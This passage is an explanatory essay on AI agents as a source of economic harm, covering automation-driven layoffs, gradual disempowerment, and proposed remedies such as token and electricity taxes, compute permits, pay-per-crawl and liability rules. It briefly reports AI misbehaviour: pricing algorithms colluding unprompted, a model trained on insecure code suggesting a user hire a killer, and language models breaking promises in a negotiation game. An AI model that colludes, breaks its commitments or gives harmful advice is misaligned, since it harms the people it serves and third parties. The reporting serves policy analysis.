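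If a basic income raised that recovery from 30 to 50 percent, the excess in the example would shrink from 30 tasks to about 21, although each firm would automate slightly more. Santens cites Alaska's yearly payment to every resident, which did not reduce overall employment and slightly increased part-time work. This is some evidence that people wouldn't stop working, but it doesn't show that people who lose their jobs to AI would recover more of their pay.

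### Whether the lost spending comes back

The trap depends on lost wages leaving the firms' market. The basic model leaves out spending by owners. If owners spent half of their profits on the firms' goods, each firm would still automate 61 tasks, and the best number for the firms together would still be 35.

What happens to displaced workers matters more. If they all found new jobs at the same pay, firms would lose no sales, and the 70 tasks each firm automated would also maximize their joint profit. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little, because most of the extra spending would go to rivals. Falk and Tsoukalas expect workers to recover less than their old pay, because people laid off in earlier waves suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But they acknowledge that layoffs had not reached the scale their model describes, and that the effect may be too small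 to detect if new jobs keep pace. They suggest looking for industries with many competing firms in which profits fall as layoffs mount, since cost-cutting technology should normally raise profits.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, question whether automation is a dominant strategy. In their model of a local economy, each service firm either keeps its whole team and gives it AI, or replaces part of the team with AI. A full team costs more but earns more per customer, because people can check and adapt the work.

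Suppose a firm's team has a payroll of 100, replacing some of the team with AI would save 37.5, and keeping the full team earns the firm an extra 15 percent of local demand. If all the other firms keep their teams, local demand is 261 per firm. A full team then earns an extra 39.2, which is more than layoffs would save, so the firm keeps its team. If all the others lay people off, the lost wages reduce demand to 238 per firm. A full team then earns only 35.7 extra, so the firm lays people off too. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the firms face a coordination problem, like drivers choosing which side of the road to use. Firms that expect the better outcome, where everyone keeps their teams, have no reason to depart from it.

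With these figures, however, the two outcomes coexist only if AI can replace between 36 and 39 percent of the team. Below that range every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm lays people off, as in Falk and Tsoukalas's model. If wages fall when firms lay people off, the range is narrower. Banerjee and Wang chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the figures are not a forecast.

They also stress that the income goes to AI suppliers and owners, who spend it elsewhere, rather than disappearing. The effect can go away if displaced workers quickly find jobs nearby, but those who move away take their spending with them.

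It isn't settled whether automation reduces spending across a whole country. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) simulated an economy in which households differ in skill and wealth. Automation lowered consumption when a few people owned the gains, low-skilled workers found it harder to move up, and old equipment quickly lost its value. It raised consumption when productivity rose more and more households shared in the profits. A rough comparison with American data put the present economy near the boundary between these outcomes. Bayraktar assumed the most important inputs instead of estimating them, so the simulation is better evidence of what the outcome depends on than of where the economy is heading.

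### Harm through prices

The argument for taxing automation is more complicated than the one for taxing the river mills' waste, because most of the harm is pecuniary. A worker who loses a wage of 1 is worse off by 1, but her employer no longer pays it. The lost sales in the Layoff Trap are pecuniary too. The firms make as many goods as before, and the price falls until people buy them all, so buyers save what sellers lose. Falk and Tsoukalas measure gains and losses in money, and they acknowledge in their discussion of more productive AI that falling prices let people buy more than this measure shows.

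So whether the extra automation is wasteful depends on what displaced workers do next. When a firm goes from 35 automated tasks to 65, it spends 9 more on AI and 15 more on integrating it. It also frees workers who cost it 30. If their pay matches what they produce and they find equally productive jobs, they produce 30 elsewhere and the economy gains 6. If they can produce only 9, the economy loses 15. The waste comes from people who could work and don't, so policies that get them into good jobs quickly would remove the waste without slowing automation. A tax makes more sense where such policies fail.

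Economists have known for decades that harm that works through prices can make an economy less efficient when some markets are missing. Workers can't buy insurance against their skills losing value, for example, and many can't borrow enough to retrain. But Bayraktar notes that proving such a loss requires a comparison with the best that a government facing the same limits could achieve, which he did not attempt. An automation tax may be justified, but the case for it needs more proof than the case for taxing the mills.

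Santens rejects the comparison with pollution altogether. He thinks automation is usually good and blames the harm on the human-made rule that most people need a job to have an income. He would still tax automation, but to pay for a basic income, and he wants automation to proceed as fast as it safely can.

Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities, is also mostly a harm through prices. Suppose a family pays 10 a year to rent a field that feeds it, and the landlord accepts a data centre's offer of 50. By Coase's standard the outcome is better, because the field now produces more value, but the family may go hungry. A tax of 10 for the family's loss wouldn't stop the deal, since the data centre would still outbid the family. The family would be safe if it owned the field or had enough other income to buy food. If machines outbid people on a large scale, an economy could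 pass the usual test of efficiency while many people were destitute. Economists who use that test don't claim it settles who should have what.

Pollution remedies suit cases where AI harms people directly, as crawlers and false bug reports do. Where machines compete with people for jobs, land or electricity, remedies that change who owns what and who gets an income are stronger.

### Copies of one model

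The ten mill owners make separate decisions, but thousands of AI agents may be copies of one model. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that the agents' mistakes would then happen together instead of averaging out. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion of value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

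Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 percent chance of dumping a batch of waste on any given day. If they decide separately, the river gets about one batch a day. If they are copies that always act alike, it gets nothing on most days and 100 batches on about one day in a hundred. The average is the same, but a river that can absorb three batches a day would rarely suffer in the first case and would lose its fish in the second. The simulated drivers who nearly all stayed on the crowded road suggest that such shared mistakes are possible.

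Copies may also find it easier to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which programs that can read one another's code cooperate even in a game played only once. Separate pricing algorithms have also learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in laboratories and real markets, without anyone telling them to collude. Agents like these might solve the lake mills' problem, but not the river households' problem.

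A household that wants to sue a mill can find its owner, but nobody keeps a general register of AI agents, so a victim may not know whose agent did the damage. Hadfield and Koh add that the law seldom holds people responsible for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent. Someone who tells an agent to make a million dollars may have little idea how it will do so.

### Whether agents need people

Firms in the Layoff Trap have a reason to want a limit on automation because workers are their customers. Suppose instead that they sell only to other automated firms and workers buy nothing from them. Each firm then automates 70 tasks, which also maximizes their joint profit, so a limit would no longer benefit the owners. Workers' income is 51 per firm, as low as under the fiercest competition in the table, but the owners, like the firms polluting the river, have no selfish reason to reduce the harm.

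The Layoff Trap and gradual disempowerment are connected through consumer spending. While people buy most of what firms sell, owners as a group have some interest in people having money. That interest shrinks as people's share of spending shrinks, and a tax designed to raise firms' joint profits would not replace it. The argument depends on AI displacing most human work, which has not happened. Owners also have wants of their own, so the economy might end up serving a few rich people rather than no humans at all. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power could concentrate this way, but they think owners would also hand AI the decisions that are too fast and complex for them to check.

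The households on the river had no power as customers, but people harmed by pollution could vote, and governments eventually passed laws against much of it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Oil offers some evidence on this. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries dependent on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Norway is an exception, but it had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the state gets its money. But oil states still need people as soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace many of them too.

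The right to vote protects people only if they use it in time, and the repeals of carbon charges in Australia and Canada suggest they may not. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies made rich by AI to spend heavily to influence politics.

### Agents trained to weigh harm

Developers can try to train an AI agent to care about bystanders, which nobody can do with a mill owner. Dumping a batch of waste in the river saves a mill 10 and costs the households 30, so an agent that gave their loss more than a third of the weight of its owner's gain would treat the waste instead. If agents trained this way ran all ten mills, the river would be clean without a tax or an agreement. If they ran nine, the harm would fall from 300 to 30.

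Some models left the forbidden power source alone in the survival game, which suggests that such training can work. But Hadfield and Koh stress that developers can't be sure what goal an agent has learned. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire a killer.

The developers also compete with one another, and they sell to the mill owners, not the households. An agent that spends its owner's money to protect strangers is a worse product for a selfish buyer. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar concern about bargaining. If people can choose their agents' preferences freely, each may pick a tougher negotiator, and the agents may then destroy much of the value they are bargaining over.

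For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. An agent that faithfully served the owner of a river mill would dump the mill's waste in the river. Protecting the households downstream requires an agent that sometimes puts strangers ahead of the person paying for it, and a developer that sold only such agents could lose customers to one that didn't.

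A rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a regulator could reach many agents through them, much as the American government controlled CFCs through five manufacturers. People who run models that anyone can download and alter would be harder to reach. They could train the restraint out, and in a competitive market they would gain by doing so.

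## Taxes, permits and bargaining proposed for AI agents

A government can charge an AI agent's owner for the harm the agent causes without knowing what goal it has learned. Most proposals for limiting that harm are therefore modeled on a remedy for pollution and applied to something measurable about AI. The table shows what each proposal would charge for or trade, and how far it had progressed by October 2026.

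| What is charged or traded | Who measures it | Who pays | Who receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding data to a store that agents share | The store's software | The agent's owner | Not stated | On paper |
| Each dealing between two agents | The marketplace | The agents' owners | Not stated | On paper |
| Text that AI companies sell | The seller | The seller and its customers | The government | On paper |
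| Data centres' electricity | The utility's meter | The data centre | The state | Approved by lawmakers in Virginia |
| Permits for power used to answer users | A governing body | Less efficient AI companies | More efficient ones | On paper |
| Requests to copy web pages | The network that delivers the site | The crawler's operator | The site's owner | In use since 2025 |
| Licences for text, music and images | The two parties | The AI company | The rights holder | About 280 deals |
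| Extra damages for accidents that could have been far worse | A court | The developer | Usually the victim | On paper |

### Charges inside a market for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes marketplaces where AI agents would trade with one another, connected to the open internet only through monitored channels. Owners would pay charges, which would work like Pigouvian taxes, when their agents used too much computing power, cluttered shared information or made a crash more likely.

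The main example is a fee for adding data to a shared database. Many agents search such a database before they answer a question, and repeated or worthless entries make those searches costlier and less accurate. Suppose an entry is worth 2 cents to the agent's owner and costs each of 500 other users a hundredth of a cent, or 5 cents in all. The owner gains by adding it unless the fee is more than 2 cents. Software would set the fee by comparing each new entry with verified ones. An entry that was 95 percent redundant would cost a lot to add, and new information that others could verify would cost little.

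Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful, so each database would need its own way of estimating what an entry is worth. Similarity is also a poor guide to harm, because an invented fact may resemble nothing in the database and would incur a low fee unless somebody checked it. The agents that share the database harm one another, so its operator could introduce such a fee without any government, to keep its users. People outside the market have no operator with a reason to protect them.

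The second charge is a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on the economist James Tobin's proposal to tax currency trades. An agent can send messages at almost no cost, so it can wear down the other side with offers or probe a service for weaknesses. At a tenth of a cent per message, a negotiation of 20 messages would cost 2 cents and a flood of 100,000 would cost $100. Tomašev and colleagues say the tax has risks and downsides but don't list them. One is that it taxes useful messages as much as harmful ones. It also makes bargaining more expensive, which works against the hope that agents will make private deals cheap.

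Both charges apply only inside the marketplace. They would not cover an agent that sends a false bug report to a volunteer outside it, and agents are valuable largely because they can act on the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues also expect careful agents, which spend more on safety checks, to lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. Buyers may well pay for an agent that is less likely to harm them, but they have less reason to pay for one that is less likely to harm other people.

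### Taxes on tokens, computing and electricity

A government could also tax AI companies directly. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen argue that a tax can discourage harm, move money to the people who bear the costs, and pay for regulators. In the United States, a tax can also be easier to pass, because Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority when other laws would need a larger one.

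Proposals include taxes on tokens and on computing. Tokens are the pieces of text, often short words or parts of longer ones, that a language model reads and writes. A token tax would charge an AI company for each token it sells, while a compute tax would charge for the calculations. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood considered both, partly as ways to raise revenue as income shifts from workers to owners. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, like the token tax because it penalises wasteful use.

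A token tax meant to correct harm has the flaw that Plott found in taxing a polluter's product. Suppose a false bug report is 1,000 tokens long, costs its sender 1 cent and wastes $60 of volunteers' time. A tax that covered the damage would be 6,000 times the price of the tokens, and the same tax would apply to 1,000 tokens of homework help. A 10 percent tax would add a tenth of a cent to the cost of the report. Someone who ran a downloaded model on their own computer would buy no tokens and so pay no tax.

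Electricity is easier to tax because utilities already meter it. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Bornstein and Bedi discuss an earlier proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for their carbon emissions and air pollution. They estimate that OpenAI used about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion prompts. The tax would have been about $44,000 a day, or less than two thousandths of a cent per prompt. Users would not notice that amount, but the operator of a large data centre might. Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax rate is the same for hydropower as for coal and that operators could move elsewhere.

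Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on electricity used encourages companies to save power, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to predict their needs better. A utility may build capacity for a data centre that then uses less than expected, and recover the cost from other customers. Ohio's electricity tariff addresses this by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 30 pays for 85, though critics still see flaws in the tariff's protection.

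Neither tax distinguishes AI from other computing. For example, the electricity that runs a search engine also helps produce data that companies use to train models. Governments would have to decide whether to charge the data centre, the model's developer or the company that uses the agent. Only the company using the agent chooses its task, but developers are fewer and easier to reach. Faivre and Cen think that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poorly suited to taxation.

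### Permits for computing power

Bornstein and Bedi prefer a permit market for the power that AI companies use to answer their users' requests. They would exempt the training of new models, because they fear that limiting it would hold back research. Each year a governing body would give free permits to companies above a certain size. Companies could trade permits or save them for later, and would face a heavy penalty for using more power than their permits covered.

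A company's permits would equal the amount of computing it does, multiplied by a benchmark for the power each unit should take. The body could adjust the result, for instance to reward clean energy. Suppose the benchmark is 10 and two companies each do 100 units of computing, so each gets 1,000 permits. One company needs only 8 permits per unit and sells its spare 200 to the other, which needs 12. The sale earns the efficient company money and gives the other a reason to use less power per unit.

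Despite its name, this scheme doesn't cap total power use. If both companies double their computing, they get twice as many permits, and their combined power use rises from 2,000 to 4,000 without either breaking the rules. Europe's free permits for steel also depend on output, but the EU limits the total.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model would do less computing if they had to trade permits for it. A company there suffers a loss of 1/x^k when it does x units of computing, and each unit costs a. It stops at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), which is 10 units if k = 1 and a = 0.01. If permits for one unit trade at a price b, it stops at (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), or about 7.1 units if b is also 0.01. The number of permits doesn't appear in this formula, so the price alone reduces computing, as a tax would. Bornstein and Bedi assumed that price instead of deriving it from a limited supply.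 They also held each company's allowance fixed, whereas under their benchmark rule it would grow with the company's output.

They hope that small companies and universities would profit from selling spare permits. But only companies above the size threshold would receive permits, so the smallest would have none to sell. Someone would also have to meter the power used for answering requests separately from the power used for training, and in Surat it took years to install reliable meters. A fixed total would solve the problem of growth, though free permits could then enrich the few companies that held them.

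Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that scarcity makes companies efficient. DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost while American export rules limited its access to chips. That suggests developers can economise when they must, but it isn't a test of permits.

### Paying to copy web pages

Payment for crawling has gone further than any of these schemes. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, introduced a trial service called pay per crawl. A site's owner can let an AI company's crawler in free, block it or set a price per request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets an error message with the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner.

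Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, see Pigou's logic in charging crawlers for access, because the crawler's operator pays for a cost it imposes on others. But a Pigouvian tax equals the harm, whereas a site owner can charge whatever operators will pay. The crawler that cost Read the Docs $5,000 downloaded 73 terabytes, so the harm was about 7 cents per gigabyte, or less than a thousandth of a cent for a 100-kilobyte page. Most owners who charge would probably want to be paid for their content as well. The arrangement is closer to Coase's bargaining, since the owner gains a right to refuse access and can then sell that access.

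A site's right to charge crawlers depends on software that can detect them. Bots that pose as people, as some did on Wikipedia, pay nothing. A small site also has little bargaining power, because a crawler can do without its pages. Posted prices don't show how many operators pay them.

Larger owners negotiate licences instead. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports about 280 such deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. One, between OpenAI and the newspaper owner News Corp, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. The paper also cites a count of 97 American copyright lawsuits against AI companies by late March. Many of these concern whether companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission. One American court has held that training on books was lawful, but the wider question remains open. Coase would have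 expected this uncertainty to hinder bargaining, because the two sides can't easily agree on a price while they disagree about who holds the right.

### Agents that bargain for their owners

A publisher can afford lawyers to negotiate a licence, but a single illustrator usually can't. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents negotiate access, credit and payment on behalf of individual creators. Shahidi and colleagues argue more broadly that transaction costs are often the cost of human labour, and that agents could do this work very cheaply and carry on many negotiations at once for months.

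Shahidi and colleagues start from Coase's 1937 article on why firms exist and write mainly about buyers and sellers. Sébastien Krier, who also worked on the DeepMind marketplace proposal, extended the idea to harm in a 2025 essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In the river example, each household's agent would negotiate with the mills' agents based on what clean water was worth to its owner. Deals that gained each household only 3 would then be worth making. The state would still define rights and enforce agreements.

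*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models make contracts with each other. Two copies of a model cross a board of 16 coloured squares, and each pays a chip of the matching colour for every step. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so on many boards they need each other's help. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over, but a player who doesn't get there scores nothing. In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but they can break these promises. Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32 percent of their promises on average, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

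The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a model turned the agreement into code that moved the chips automatically. This raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model decided at each turn whether the contract covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the corner in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a coded one and 46 percent with one in ordinary language. Contracts seldom covered every step, and players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer additional trades, often because they thought the contract was enough.

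On other boards, one player could finish without the other's help. That player lost 5 points by giving up a chip that could be worth about 70 to the other, which left plenty of room for a payment that benefited both. Without contracts, no model found a deal that left both players better off than no deal would have. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but didn't significantly help the stronger one. A mill owner in the stronger player's position would have little reason to sign such a contract.

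These results come from six models that were not the strongest of 2026, and most played each board only once. Enforcement was automatic and free. The game had no bystanders, so it can't show whether better contracts between agents would help or hurt third parties.

### What cheaper bargaining leaves unsolved

Agents could remove some of the obstacles that kept the river households from making a deal. They could find the other households, ask what each would pay, draft the contract and check the water every night. But they would not make anyone honest about costs, since a mill that could treat its waste for 10 would still gain by having its agent claim 25. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information in the same way to get better prices.

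Lower bargaining costs would not prevent free-riding or an empty core, since both can occur when those costs are zero. AI agents could make free-riding worse, because an agent that faithfully served its owner might be less generous than people were in laboratory games.

A contract that required all ten households to sign would fail because four signers would do better to go ahead without the rest. AI agents might help, since they could hold to the contract if nobody could change their instructions afterwards. The method becomes more fragile as the group grows, because a single refusal would end the deal even among ten thousand households.

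Bargaining also depends on a legal right that exists before the bargaining starts, and agents can't create one. If people had the right to send false bug reports, the volunteers who receive them would have to pay the senders to stop. A sender could take the money, launch a thousand more agents and ask again. An owner on the river who wanted such a payment at least had to build a mill. Bargaining over harm that is this easy to produce can work only if the law gives the right to the person harmed.

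Differences in agents' ability are a further problem. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. A power company with the best agent could therefore pay less to settle with the villages near its chimneys. Easier negotiation also creates more messages to sort through. Shahidi and colleagues note that job seekers who use AI can flood employers with applications, which makes the right candidate harder to find. They leave open whether agents will make people better off overall.

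### Liability, and finding an agent's owner

A court can act after the harm, without a marketplace or metering, but some AI accidents could cost more than any developer can pay. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed extending punitive damages to accidents that did limited harm but could have been much worse, in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. American courts usually award these damages, on top of compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct.

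Suppose a certain kind of failure usually does $10 million of harm, but one time in a thousand it does $300 billion. A developer with only $20 billion could not pay the other $280 billion after a disaster. To make the developer's expected payments match the expected harm, a court would spread that shortfall over the 999 ordinary accidents, adding about $280 million to each. The developer would then pay $290 million for an accident that did $10 million of harm.

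The court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, and small changes in that estimate would greatly change the damages. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation, and here they would be 28 times the compensation. Weil would also hold developers of the most advanced systems liable without proof of carelessness and require them to carry insurance.

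His proposal suits a rare disaster caused by one company better than small harms caused by thousands of agents, where victims may not know whom to sue. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind propose giving every agent an unforgeable identity, recorded in a central register and linked to a legal owner. Any agent created by that agent would be linked to the same owner. Tamper-proof records would help investigators trace harm back to a decision. The researchers admit that whoever controlled this system could abuse it.

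They would also require a deposit before an agent took on a risky task. If an AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. A similar deposit might have suited curl when it still paid rewards. Suppose a nonsense report has a 1 percent chance of earning 500, and so earns 5 on average. If curl kept a deposit of 6 on each report that failed, the sender would lose an average of 5.94 in deposits, more than the report earned. A researcher who was right four times in five would lose an average of 1.20 in deposits and earn 400 in rewards.

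Bornstein and Bedi suggest that AI developers pay a deposit, refunded with interest if their model causes no safety problems within a set time. They cite Michigan, where 95 percent of bottles were being returned a year after the state introduced deposits. Checking that a model has caused no harm is much harder than checking that a bottle has been returned.

Crawlers that use Cloudflare's payment service must already sign their requests with a digital key, which identifies the operator but not the person an agent is working for. Identification only works if websites turn away agents without it, which may also shut out people who want to stay anonymous. Shahidi and colleagues describe one alternative, a system that scans people's irises to prove that each account belongs to a different human, but it would need mass adoption to make much difference.

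If victims can't find an agent's owner, courts could in principle divide the damages among model developers by market share, as California did with the makers of the drug DES. But careful developers would then pay for careless rivals' mistakes.

The most concrete step is a European Union directive, adopted in 2024, that extends liability for defective products to software and its updates. It will apply to products sold from December 2026. People can claim without proving carelessness, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would not compensate a volunteer for time spent checking false bug reports.
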